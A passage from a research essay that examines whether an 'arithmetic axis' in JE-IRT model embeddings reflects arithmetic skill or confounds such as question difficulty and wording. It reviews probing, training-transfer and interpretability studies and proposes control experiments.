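Difficulty affects the axis through the lengths of the embeddings when the means are unscaled, and it may also affect their directions. If the axis tracks difficulty, harder questions will score higher (or lower) even among those that require no calculation. How much this matters depends partly on how well an encoder can identify hard questions from their text.

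Paquin and Jain measured this for MMLU. They estimated each question's difficulty from their models' answers, then tried to predict it from properties of the question. The table shows the share of the variance in difficulty that each set of predictors explained on held-out questions.

| Predictors | All of MMLU | STEM | Non-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Nine measures of the question's complexity | 3.3% | 7.3% | 3.6% |
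| Eight measures of the answer options | 6.8% | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| Text encoder | 12.7% | 13.3% | 11.1% |
| Subject | 13.5% | 12.5% | 12.0% |
| Text encoder and subject | 16.0% | 15.8% | 14.3% |

Difficulty estimates from two separate halves of the models had a correlation of 0.992, so noise in the estimates does not explain these low numbers. Paquin and Jain used a single small encoder, MiniLM, and a larger one might do better, although they call MiniLM's result a ceiling on what text can reveal.

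Adding the encoder to the subject labels raises the explained variance by only 2.4 percentage points (before rounding), so the labels also account for about four fifths of what the encoder explains. Difficulty is therefore a more plausible explanation for how the arithmetic axis ranks whole subjects than for how it ranks questions within a subject. An encoder can identify a question as college physics, and so predict that it is hard, but it has little information about which physics questions are the hardest.

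The answer options are a better guide to a question's difficulty than the question's complexity is. Questions were harder when the most tempting wrong option closely resembled the right one. Numerical options may often be this similar, which would make difficulty harder to separate from the presence of digits.

A single correction for difficulty may not work across MMLU. Questions with a higher proportion of named entities, such as people and places, were harder in STEM subjects but not elsewhere. Errors in the benchmark also affect estimated difficulty, so a question that looks hard may just have a wrong answer key, especially in virology. The questions that Gema and colleagues had flagged as faulty were on average 1.96 units harder than the others, on a scale with a standard deviation of 2.24.

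### Questions on which models disagree

Difficulty can also make a probe seem to have found something specific to one model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's hidden activations contain information about whether it will answer correctly that an outside observer lacks. They tested three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM1K. GSM1K contains 1,000 school word problems in the style of GSM8K.

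For each model, they fitted a linear probe to activations at the last token of the question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They then fitted probes to the activations of the other models, and of a text-embedding model, to predict the correctness of the same answers. If Llama's activations contain information about Llama that Gemma's lack, a probe on Llama's activations should predict Llama's correctness better than a probe on Gemma's.

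On the full test sets, models' own activations gave no reliable advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suspected this was because the models mostly succeed on the same questions. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so signs that Gemma will succeed also predict that Llama will.

They therefore kept the same probes but tested them only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. The table gives the AUC of the probe on the model's own activations minus the AUC of the best probe on another model's activations. These results come from a version of the experiment that adds a larger model, Qwen 3 32B.

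| Model predicted | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | Mintaka (facts) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.034 | +0.025 | +0.023 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.018 | +0.020 | +0.032 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.015 | +0.015 | +0.016 | −0.004 |
| Qwen 3 32B | +0.022 | +0.015 | 0.000 | −0.009 |

Linear probes did slightly better with a model's own activations than with other models' activations on factual questions, but no better on mathematics. Small neural networks showed the same pattern. On GSM1K, other models' activations usually did better, though each pair of the original three models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its problems.

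The lack of an advantage in mathematics is more convincing because the test favours a model's own probe. When exactly one of two models is right, any sign in Gemma's activations that Gemma will succeed leads to the wrong prediction for Llama. Other models' probes still did as well as the model's own. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any of the models can represent, whereas success on facts depends partly on what a particular model has memorised.

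Apart from Qwen 3 32B, the models have only seven to nine billion parameters, and a different kind of probe might find private information that these probes missed. As with the earlier correctness probes, each probe ranks questions for only one model, so some models could still be much better at arithmetic than others. For the arithmetic axis, the result mainly shows that an axis can predict which mathematics questions a model gets right from properties of the problem, without containing any information about that model's skill.

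Ashuach and colleagues also tested the role of vocabulary by replacing each question with a sentence listing only its nouns and named entities. On MATH, the probes kept 75.6% of their advantage over chance, probably because terms such as "eigenvalue" indicate topic and difficulty. On GSM1K they kept none, with an AUC of about 0.49. One could give the JE-IRT adapter similar lists. If the virology and chemistry calculations still scored highly, their vocabulary would be enough to explain the result.

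Restricting a test to disagreements is useful for JE-IRT because it removes difficulty from the formula. If exactly one of models A and B answers a question correctly, and their answers are otherwise independent, the predicted chance that it was A is

P(A was right) = σ((m_A − m_B) · q/‖q‖)

The length ‖q‖, which represents difficulty, cancels, so in the earlier example with models at (3, 0) and (0, 3) and a question along (0.8, 0.6), this chance is σ(0.6) = 65% whether the question's embedding has length 1.5 or 3. A researcher could use this to check whether the model further along the arithmetic axis tends to win on calculation questions but not on recall questions from the same subjects.

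### Stronger controls

The most direct way to find out what the adapter has learned is to retrain it on altered answers and refit the axis each time. Each alteration keeps some of the information in the response matrix and destroys the rest:

| Answers used for training | Information that remains |
|---|---|
| Each question gets the column of a random other question | no link between text and answers |
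| Questions exchange columns only within their subject or benchmark | differences between subjects and benchmarks |
| Every cell becomes the question's average accuracy | difficulty |
| Answers simulated from one strength per model and one difficulty per question | difficulty and general strength |

If an adapter trained on average accuracy still ranks physics and prevalence questions highly, difficulty and wording are enough to produce the axis. If this ranking appears only when the adapter is trained on the real answers, the axis depends on which models succeed on which questions. In a small test with ten models, Yao and colleagues found that JE-IRT learns about as well from probabilities as from right-or-wrong answers, so training on averages requires no new method. Each version needs several training runs with different random starts.

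Random axes provide a baseline for judging a result. A completely random direction in 256 dimensions is too easy to beat, because its cosine with any given vector is typically only about 0.06. Axes fitted to random sets of three MMLU subjects, as suggested earlier, give a fairer comparison, and there are 29,260 such sets.

Noël's results show why this baseline matters. Noël took a published method that subtracts the activations for one version of a prompt from those for another, and randomly chose whether to reverse the subtraction for each pair. This made the resulting directions meaningless but left the data and method otherwise unchanged. On average, they still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, partly because the score used each model's best layer and ignored the direction's sign.

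Choosing the top question in each subject also selects extremes. Even a random axis has a top virology question, and a reader looking for a theme in six top questions may well find one. A fairer test would mix the top questions from the real axis with top questions from random axes, and ask people who don't know which is which to mark the ones that require a calculation.

Noël also varied the wording of the prompts used to build the direction. Directions built with the same wording from different halves of the questions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those built with different wordings averaged 0.37. Similarly, an arithmetic axis could be almost identical when fitted to two random halves of MMLU mathematics, but quite different when fitted to GSM8K or MathQA.

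Matched pairs of questions can control several correlates at once. For example, both questions could begin "In a town of 50,000 people, 200 have chronic hepatitis B" and offer the options 0.4%, 5%, 40% and 90%. The first asks what percentage of the town has chronic hepatitis B, which requires dividing 200 by 50,000 to get 0.4%. The second asks roughly what percentage of adults who catch the virus develop a chronic infection, which requires knowing that it is about 5%. The questions share the same numbers, options, topic and approximate length, but only the first needs a calculation.

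If the axis is unrelated to calculation, the calculation version should score higher in about half of such pairs. The chance of it scoring higher in at least 60 of 100 pairs is only about 3%. One version may also be easier than the other, so the set should include some pairs in which the recall question is harder and some in which the calculation question is harder.

Researchers can also overcorrect for difficulty. A question may be hard for a particular group of models because it requires calculation, so removing all differences in difficulty could remove part of the ability. The correction is therefore a strict test, and an axis that fails it may still reflect arithmetic.

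### A checklist for the arithmetic axis

Yao and colleagues have published their code and data, so most of these tests need only new labels, new question texts or retraining, and no further answers from the 112 models. The last column shows what their paper reports.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would count against it | Done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text encoder's view of mathematics | Fit the same axis to the raw vectors | The ranking changes | Yes, and it changes |
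| Numbers | Compare questions with equally many numerals | Calculation questions still score higher | No, only single examples |
| Vocabulary | Predict scores from word counts | Calculation questions exceed the prediction | No |
| Length | Match the groups on length | The ranking stays the same | No |
| Answer format | Balance options and written answers in both groups | Written calculations also score highly | No |
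| Source benchmark or subject | Subtract each source's mean direction | Calculation questions still rank first within subjects | Partly: top questions in six subjects, without the subtraction |
| Difficulty | Retrain on average accuracy alone | The ranking disappears | No |
| General strength and difficulty together | Retrain on simulated answers | The ranking disappears | No |
| Choice of subjects | Fit axes to random sets of three subjects | The real axis separates calculation from recall better than nearly all of them | No, only one other axis, for biology |
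| Several surface features at once | Score matched pairs | The calculation version usually scores higher | No |

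## Testing for a capability by changing questions and models

The capability reading predicts what would happen if a question stopped requiring arithmetic, or if a language model got better at arithmetic. Testing these predictions requires new answers, either to altered questions or from altered models.

### Moving a model embedding

Researchers can't run the usual causal test on a JE-IRT model embedding, because changing the embedding changes only the forecast of the model's answers. Even the change in the forecast reveals nothing about what the axis represents. If we add δ times the arithmetic axis v to the embedding m, the predicted log-odds of a correct answer change by

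(m + δv) · q/‖q‖ − m · q/‖q‖ = δ(v · q)/‖q‖ = δs

where s is the question's alignment score. With δ = 1 and s = 0.6, a predicted chance of 50% rises to 65%. Questions with higher alignment scores always gain more, whatever the axis represents, so an axis fitted to random labels would give the same pattern.

### Changing the question

The organ pipe question from MMLU's college physics subject suits this kind of test because it requires both a fact (the pipe produces only odd multiples of its lowest frequency) and a multiplication (3 × 131 = 393). A researcher could compare four versions:

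- **Original:** the question as it stands.
- **Products supplied:** the text adds that 131 × 2 = 262, 131 × 3 = 393 and 131 × 4 = 524. This removes the multiplication without revealing which product is correct.
- **Rule supplied:** the text adds that the pipe produces only odd multiples, so only the multiplication is left.
- **Calculation removed:** the pipe and the numbers stay, but the question asks whether the next harmonic is two, three or four times the lowest frequency.

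The researcher would write such versions of many questions and compare two groups of models with the same overall accuracy, one far along the arithmetic axis and one not. The table uses invented numbers to show how many percentage points the first group might lead by under three explanations.

| Version | Axis tracks only wording | Axis tracks difficulty | Axis tracks arithmetic skill |
|---|---|---|---|
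| Original | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Products supplied | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Rule supplied | 0 | 5 | 14 |
| Calculation removed | 0 | 5 | 1 |

If the axis only sorts questions by their wording, a model's position along it does not predict its success. The other two columns are versions of the success and capability readings. Under both, supplying the products reduces the lead, so this result alone would not distinguish arithmetic from difficulty. Comparing it with the result of supplying the rule does distinguish them, because both kinds of help make the question easier but only supplying the products removes the arithmetic. If the shared cause were a preference for numerical answer options, the lead would stay near 12 points as long as the options were numerical.

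The gap between two models in percentage points also shrinks when a question becomes easy. Two models whose log-odds differ by 0.5 are 12 points apart when their success rates are around 50%, but less than 5 points apart when they are around 90%. Comparing log-odds avoids this problem unless many models score 0% or 100%.

Giving the models a calculator would test something slightly different. It would help them only to carry out calculations, and they would still have to decide what to calculate and how to use the tool. Models not trained to use tools might even do worse with a calculator.

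Researchers can also compute new alignment scores for the altered questions without collecting answers from the models. The scores should fall when a change removes the calculation but keeps the wording similar, but the text encoder may give both versions nearly the same embedding.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, studied a related problem with hidden activations. They created 210 sets of eight queries, each set about one scenario. Half of the queries in each set require processing, such as arithmetic or comparison, and the other half only require looking something up. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, applied before the model began to answer, distinguished the two kinds with 97.3% accuracy on 920 test queries, most of them from new scenarios.

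They also wrote 220 queries with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to check live data, but the requested number is already in the query. On these queries, probes on four language models labelled all three properties under study correctly 20 to 24 percentage points more often than the best text-based classifier. The text-based classifiers included one that used sentence embeddings.

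This is a reason to doubt that a text encoder reliably represents whether a question needs a calculation. JE-IRT's adapter may do better than the classifiers in this comparison, because it can combine the encoder's features non-linearly. The probes also detect only whether a query needs a calculation, and a model may represent that need but still get the calculation wrong.

### Changing the model

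The other approach is to compare a language model with a copy trained further in mathematics. Both answer the same questions, and the researcher fits an embedding for each while keeping the question embeddings fixed. Yao and colleagues fit new models into JE-IRT this way, but they don't compare a model before and after training.

If m₀ is the embedding before training and m₁ the embedding after it, the predicted gain in log-odds on a question is

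(m₁ − m₀) · q/‖q‖

If training improves only arithmetic and the axis represents arithmetic, then m₁ − m₀ = δv and the gain is δs. Within virology or chemistry, questions with high alignment scores should then gain most, and those with scores near zero should hardly change. The arbitrary shift in JE-IRT embeddings cancels in m₁ − m₀ because it adds the same vector to both.

To avoid circularity, the researcher has to fit both embeddings without the virology and chemistry questions, then compare the predicted gains with the real ones. The difference between two embeddings contains the errors of both, so the test needs several pairs of models. It also needs copies given the same amount of training on something else, because almost any extra training can change how a model presents its answers.

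### Mathematics training and other subjects

Published studies of mathematics training compare benchmark scores instead of embeddings. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce worked solutions from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it generated its own solutions and was rewarded for correct answers.

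In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train each of two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on nearly the same problems. The table shows the change in each score in percentage points, with fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning second.

| Benchmark | Qwen (2025 study) | Qwen (2026 study) | Gemma (2026 study) |
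|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | +24.6 / +27.4 | +12.2 / +11.9 | −0.6 / +2.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | +13.3 / +15.1 | +13.7 / +4.9 | −5.3 / −2.2 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | −2.8 / +2.6 | +0.3 / +0.9 | −4.9 / −0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −7.8 / +10.9 | −10.6 / +5.9 | −21.6 / +0.3 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +57.9 / +54.7 | +7.5 / +11.8 | −19.7 / −4.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −26.9 / +0.8 | −44.2 / −6.6 | −45.4 / −1.2 |
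| HaluEval (detecting false content) | −33.4 / +5.0 | −35.8 / −6.7 | −61.2 / −1.0 |

Huan and colleagues conclude that the benefits of reinforcement learning carry over to other subjects, while fine-tuning often makes models worse at tasks that require little reasoning. Both studies support the claim about fine-tuning. One likely reason is that fine-tuning changes a model's output more than reinforcement learning does. Huan and colleagues measured the change with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to possible next words. On IFEval prompts, the divergence was 0.283 for one of their fine-tuned models and 0.019 for the reinforcement learning model.

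The results for science are less consistent. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen's GPQA-Diamond score by 15.1 points in one study and 4.9 in the other, from almost the same starting score. In the 2026 study, fine-tuning helped more than reinforcement learning. Gemma's score fell by 2.2 points after reinforcement learning, but this could be chance because GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions. Gemma also gained only two points in mathematics, so there was little improvement to carry over to science.

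Some of the largest changes probably have nothing to do with ability. Before training, the same Qwen model scored 10.7% on ACPBench in one study and 54.3% in the other, so the gain of over 50 points in the 2025 study must depend heavily on how the researchers ran the test. Huan and colleagues average the relative gains on four non-mathematical reasoning benchmarks, and ACPBench accounts for about 87% of that average for the reinforcement learning model. Both fine-tuned models in the 2026 study scored 0.0% on HaluEval. Random yes-or-no answers would score far higher, so the models were probably not answering in the expected form, which would look like a lost ability in a response matrix.

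Neither study separates questions that need a calculation from those that don't, which is the comparison that matters for the arithmetic axis. GPQA-Diamond covers physics, chemistry and biology, so gains on it could come from calculations or from better reasoning in general. HEAD-QA is closer to virology, and Qwen's scores on it barely changed. But Cheng and colleagues scored it by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the model couldn't write out a calculation.

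Mathematics training also teaches models more than arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions to 240 mathematics, science and programming questions before and after reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each question. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but in 12.7% of attempts after training, the model used a method it hadn't used in its 16 earlier attempts at that question.

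On the competition problems of AIME 2024, the success rate for a single attempt rose from 15.7% to 33.5% after training. However, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90.0% to 83.3% (from 27 problems to 25). Training therefore seems to have made successful methods more frequent without increasing the number of problems the model could solve. A response matrix with one answer per question can't show whether the model used successful methods more often or calculated better.

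*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) tests whether mathematics training helps more when the training problems share a topic with the test problems or when they share a method of reasoning. Across five base models and two sets of problems, a shared method helped more in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 points in one set and 14.3 in the other. The same-topic problems were nevertheless more similar to the test problems in wording and text embeddings.

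This result makes it more plausible that a skill can matter more than a subject label, and it shows that text similarity can be a poor guide to which problems share a skill. But all the problems were mathematical. A similar experiment for the arithmetic axis would train one copy of a model on everyday calculations and another on virology facts, then compare their gains on virology calculations.

### Addition inside a model

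Experiments on hidden activations can show directly that different tasks use the same internal components. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has an internal feature that is active both when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59, and when it predicts the end time of an observation in an astronomical table.

The feature also helps the model predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, although the citation doesn't mention addition. When researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

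In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model plain sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month is six months after August. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, because August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, take part in the addition in all four tasks.

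To test this, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activations from one prompt into another. After they copied from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". These transfers gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Copying from a month question into a plain sum gave the expected total, or that total plus 100, over 60% of the time.

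They also fitted probes to plain sums and used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, though they had to make the signal ten times its normal strength. So for this model and these small sums, a direction fitted to one kind of question causally affects its answers to other kinds.

A model can calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer. The model got cases such as twenty months after October wrong, but copying its activations into a plain sum produced the correct total of 30 in 63% of attempts. It had done the addition but failed to convert the total to a month.

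*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) reports a similar result for Gemma 2 2B. On a set of three-digit addition problems, about half of which the model got wrong, several kinds of probe could still read the first digit of the correct total with over 90% accuracy, although a probe that predicted the digit from a single weighted sum failed. Error detectors trained on these problems were also over 80% accurate on the addition steps of GSM8K word problems.

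A model can therefore calculate correctly and still get a 0 in the response matrix. An axis learned from answers measures how often models turn their abilities into correct answers, which may differ from what their activations contain.

### What a probe finds and what a model uses

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested how often a quantity that a probe can read also affects a model's answer. They had three language models, GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, add and multiply numbers below 100. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21. A probe for the last digit could therefore succeed by detecting the product 21 instead. To separate such cases, they tested four claims about each quantity:

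1. **It is decodable.** The average activations differ between its values by more than they would with shuffled labels.
2. **It forms a shape.** The activations follow a recognisable curve, such as a helix.
3. **It owns the shape.** The evidence for the curve gets stronger after the removal of related quantities.
4. **The model uses the shape.** Deleting its directions affects the correct answer's score more than deleting random directions does.

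They repeated the tests for many combinations of quantity, model, layer and preprocessing. Without preprocessing, the quantity was decodable in 89% of 1,620 combinations. Across all preprocessing settings, 1,330 combinations received a result for ownership. Of these, 253 (19%) passed for ownership, and only 46 (3.5%) passed all four tests.

Passing the ownership test didn't make causal use more likely. Deleting the shape had a clear effect on the answer for 41% of the combinations that owned their shape and 42% of those that didn't. The ownership rate is low partly because the rule is strict. A quantity fails if removing the related quantities weakens the evidence at all, so quantities that depend entirely on others, such as the last digit of a product, are almost certain to fail.

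For the arithmetic axis, the related quantities would include digits, difficulty and the number of steps.

### Skill directions within one model

In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) looked for skill directions without choosing the skills in advance. They recorded the activations of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-3B on 50,000 worked mathematics solutions, averaged them over each solution, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the averages varied most. GPT-5 then named each direction based on the solutions at its two ends. In both models, the second direction separated elementary numerical computation from abstract theory.

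They used these directions to choose training data. For Llama, they first tested 20 candidate sets, each with a short training run on 1,000 examples. The results had a correlation of 0.73 with those of full training. They then trained the models on solutions at the more promising end of a direction:

| Model and test | Random training data | Data chosen by activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH-500 | 30.6% | 34.5% |
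| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AMC competition problems | 20.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 86.0% | 84.5% |

Kang and colleagues also grouped the solutions by text embedding and trained Llama on each group. No group beat random data by as much as one percentage point on average. They conclude that the useful patterns exist only in the activations, but the comparison was uneven because they sorted solutions along several directions in the activations and picked the most promising direction, while they only divided the text embeddings into two or eight clusters. The result also doesn't show that a JE-IRT direction would be useless for choosing data, because JE-IRT's question embeddings contain information from the models' answers, which plain text embeddings lack.

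Adding a direction to Llama's activations raised the share of MATH-500 problems it solved at least once in eight attempts from 71.0% to 75.8%. Pushing the activations the opposite way raised the share to as much as 74.2%. If pushing either way helps, part of the improvement may be unrelated to the skill the direction is supposed to represent.

### From one model to many

Even a conclusive experiment on one model would not validate an axis fitted to 112 models, because a skill can be essential to every model's answers and still explain none of the differences between them. Suppose a virology question requires a definition and a division. Model A gets the definition right 90% of the time and model B 30%, and both divide correctly 90% of the time. Without lucky guesses, A answers correctly 81% of the time and B 27%, and this gap comes entirely from the definition, although both models also need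 to divide.

If we disabled division in either model, its success rate would fall to almost zero, so a causal test would correctly show that both models depend on arithmetic. But the difference in their success rates comes entirely from knowledge of the definition. An axis learned from their answers would represent that knowledge, even if the two models used identical circuits for division.

The directions also can't be carried over directly from one model to another, because each model has its own activation space. Kang and colleagues found different directions in different models. In Llama, the first direction contrasts calculus with conceptual reasoning about discrete structures such as graphs, while in Qwen it contrasts calculus with proofs about strategies in games.

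To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers would have to measure the internal mechanism in many models and compare the results with the models' positions along the axis. De Varda and colleagues have already done part of this. They found that models with more overlap between their arithmetic circuits for numerals and for words were better at sums in words. The remaining step would be to fit JE-IRT embeddings for the same models and test whether circuit overlap predicts their projection on the arithmetic axis after accounting for overall accuracy. Their 13 models would be too few for a precise answer, but researchers could make the same measurements on many of the 112 models, which are all open.
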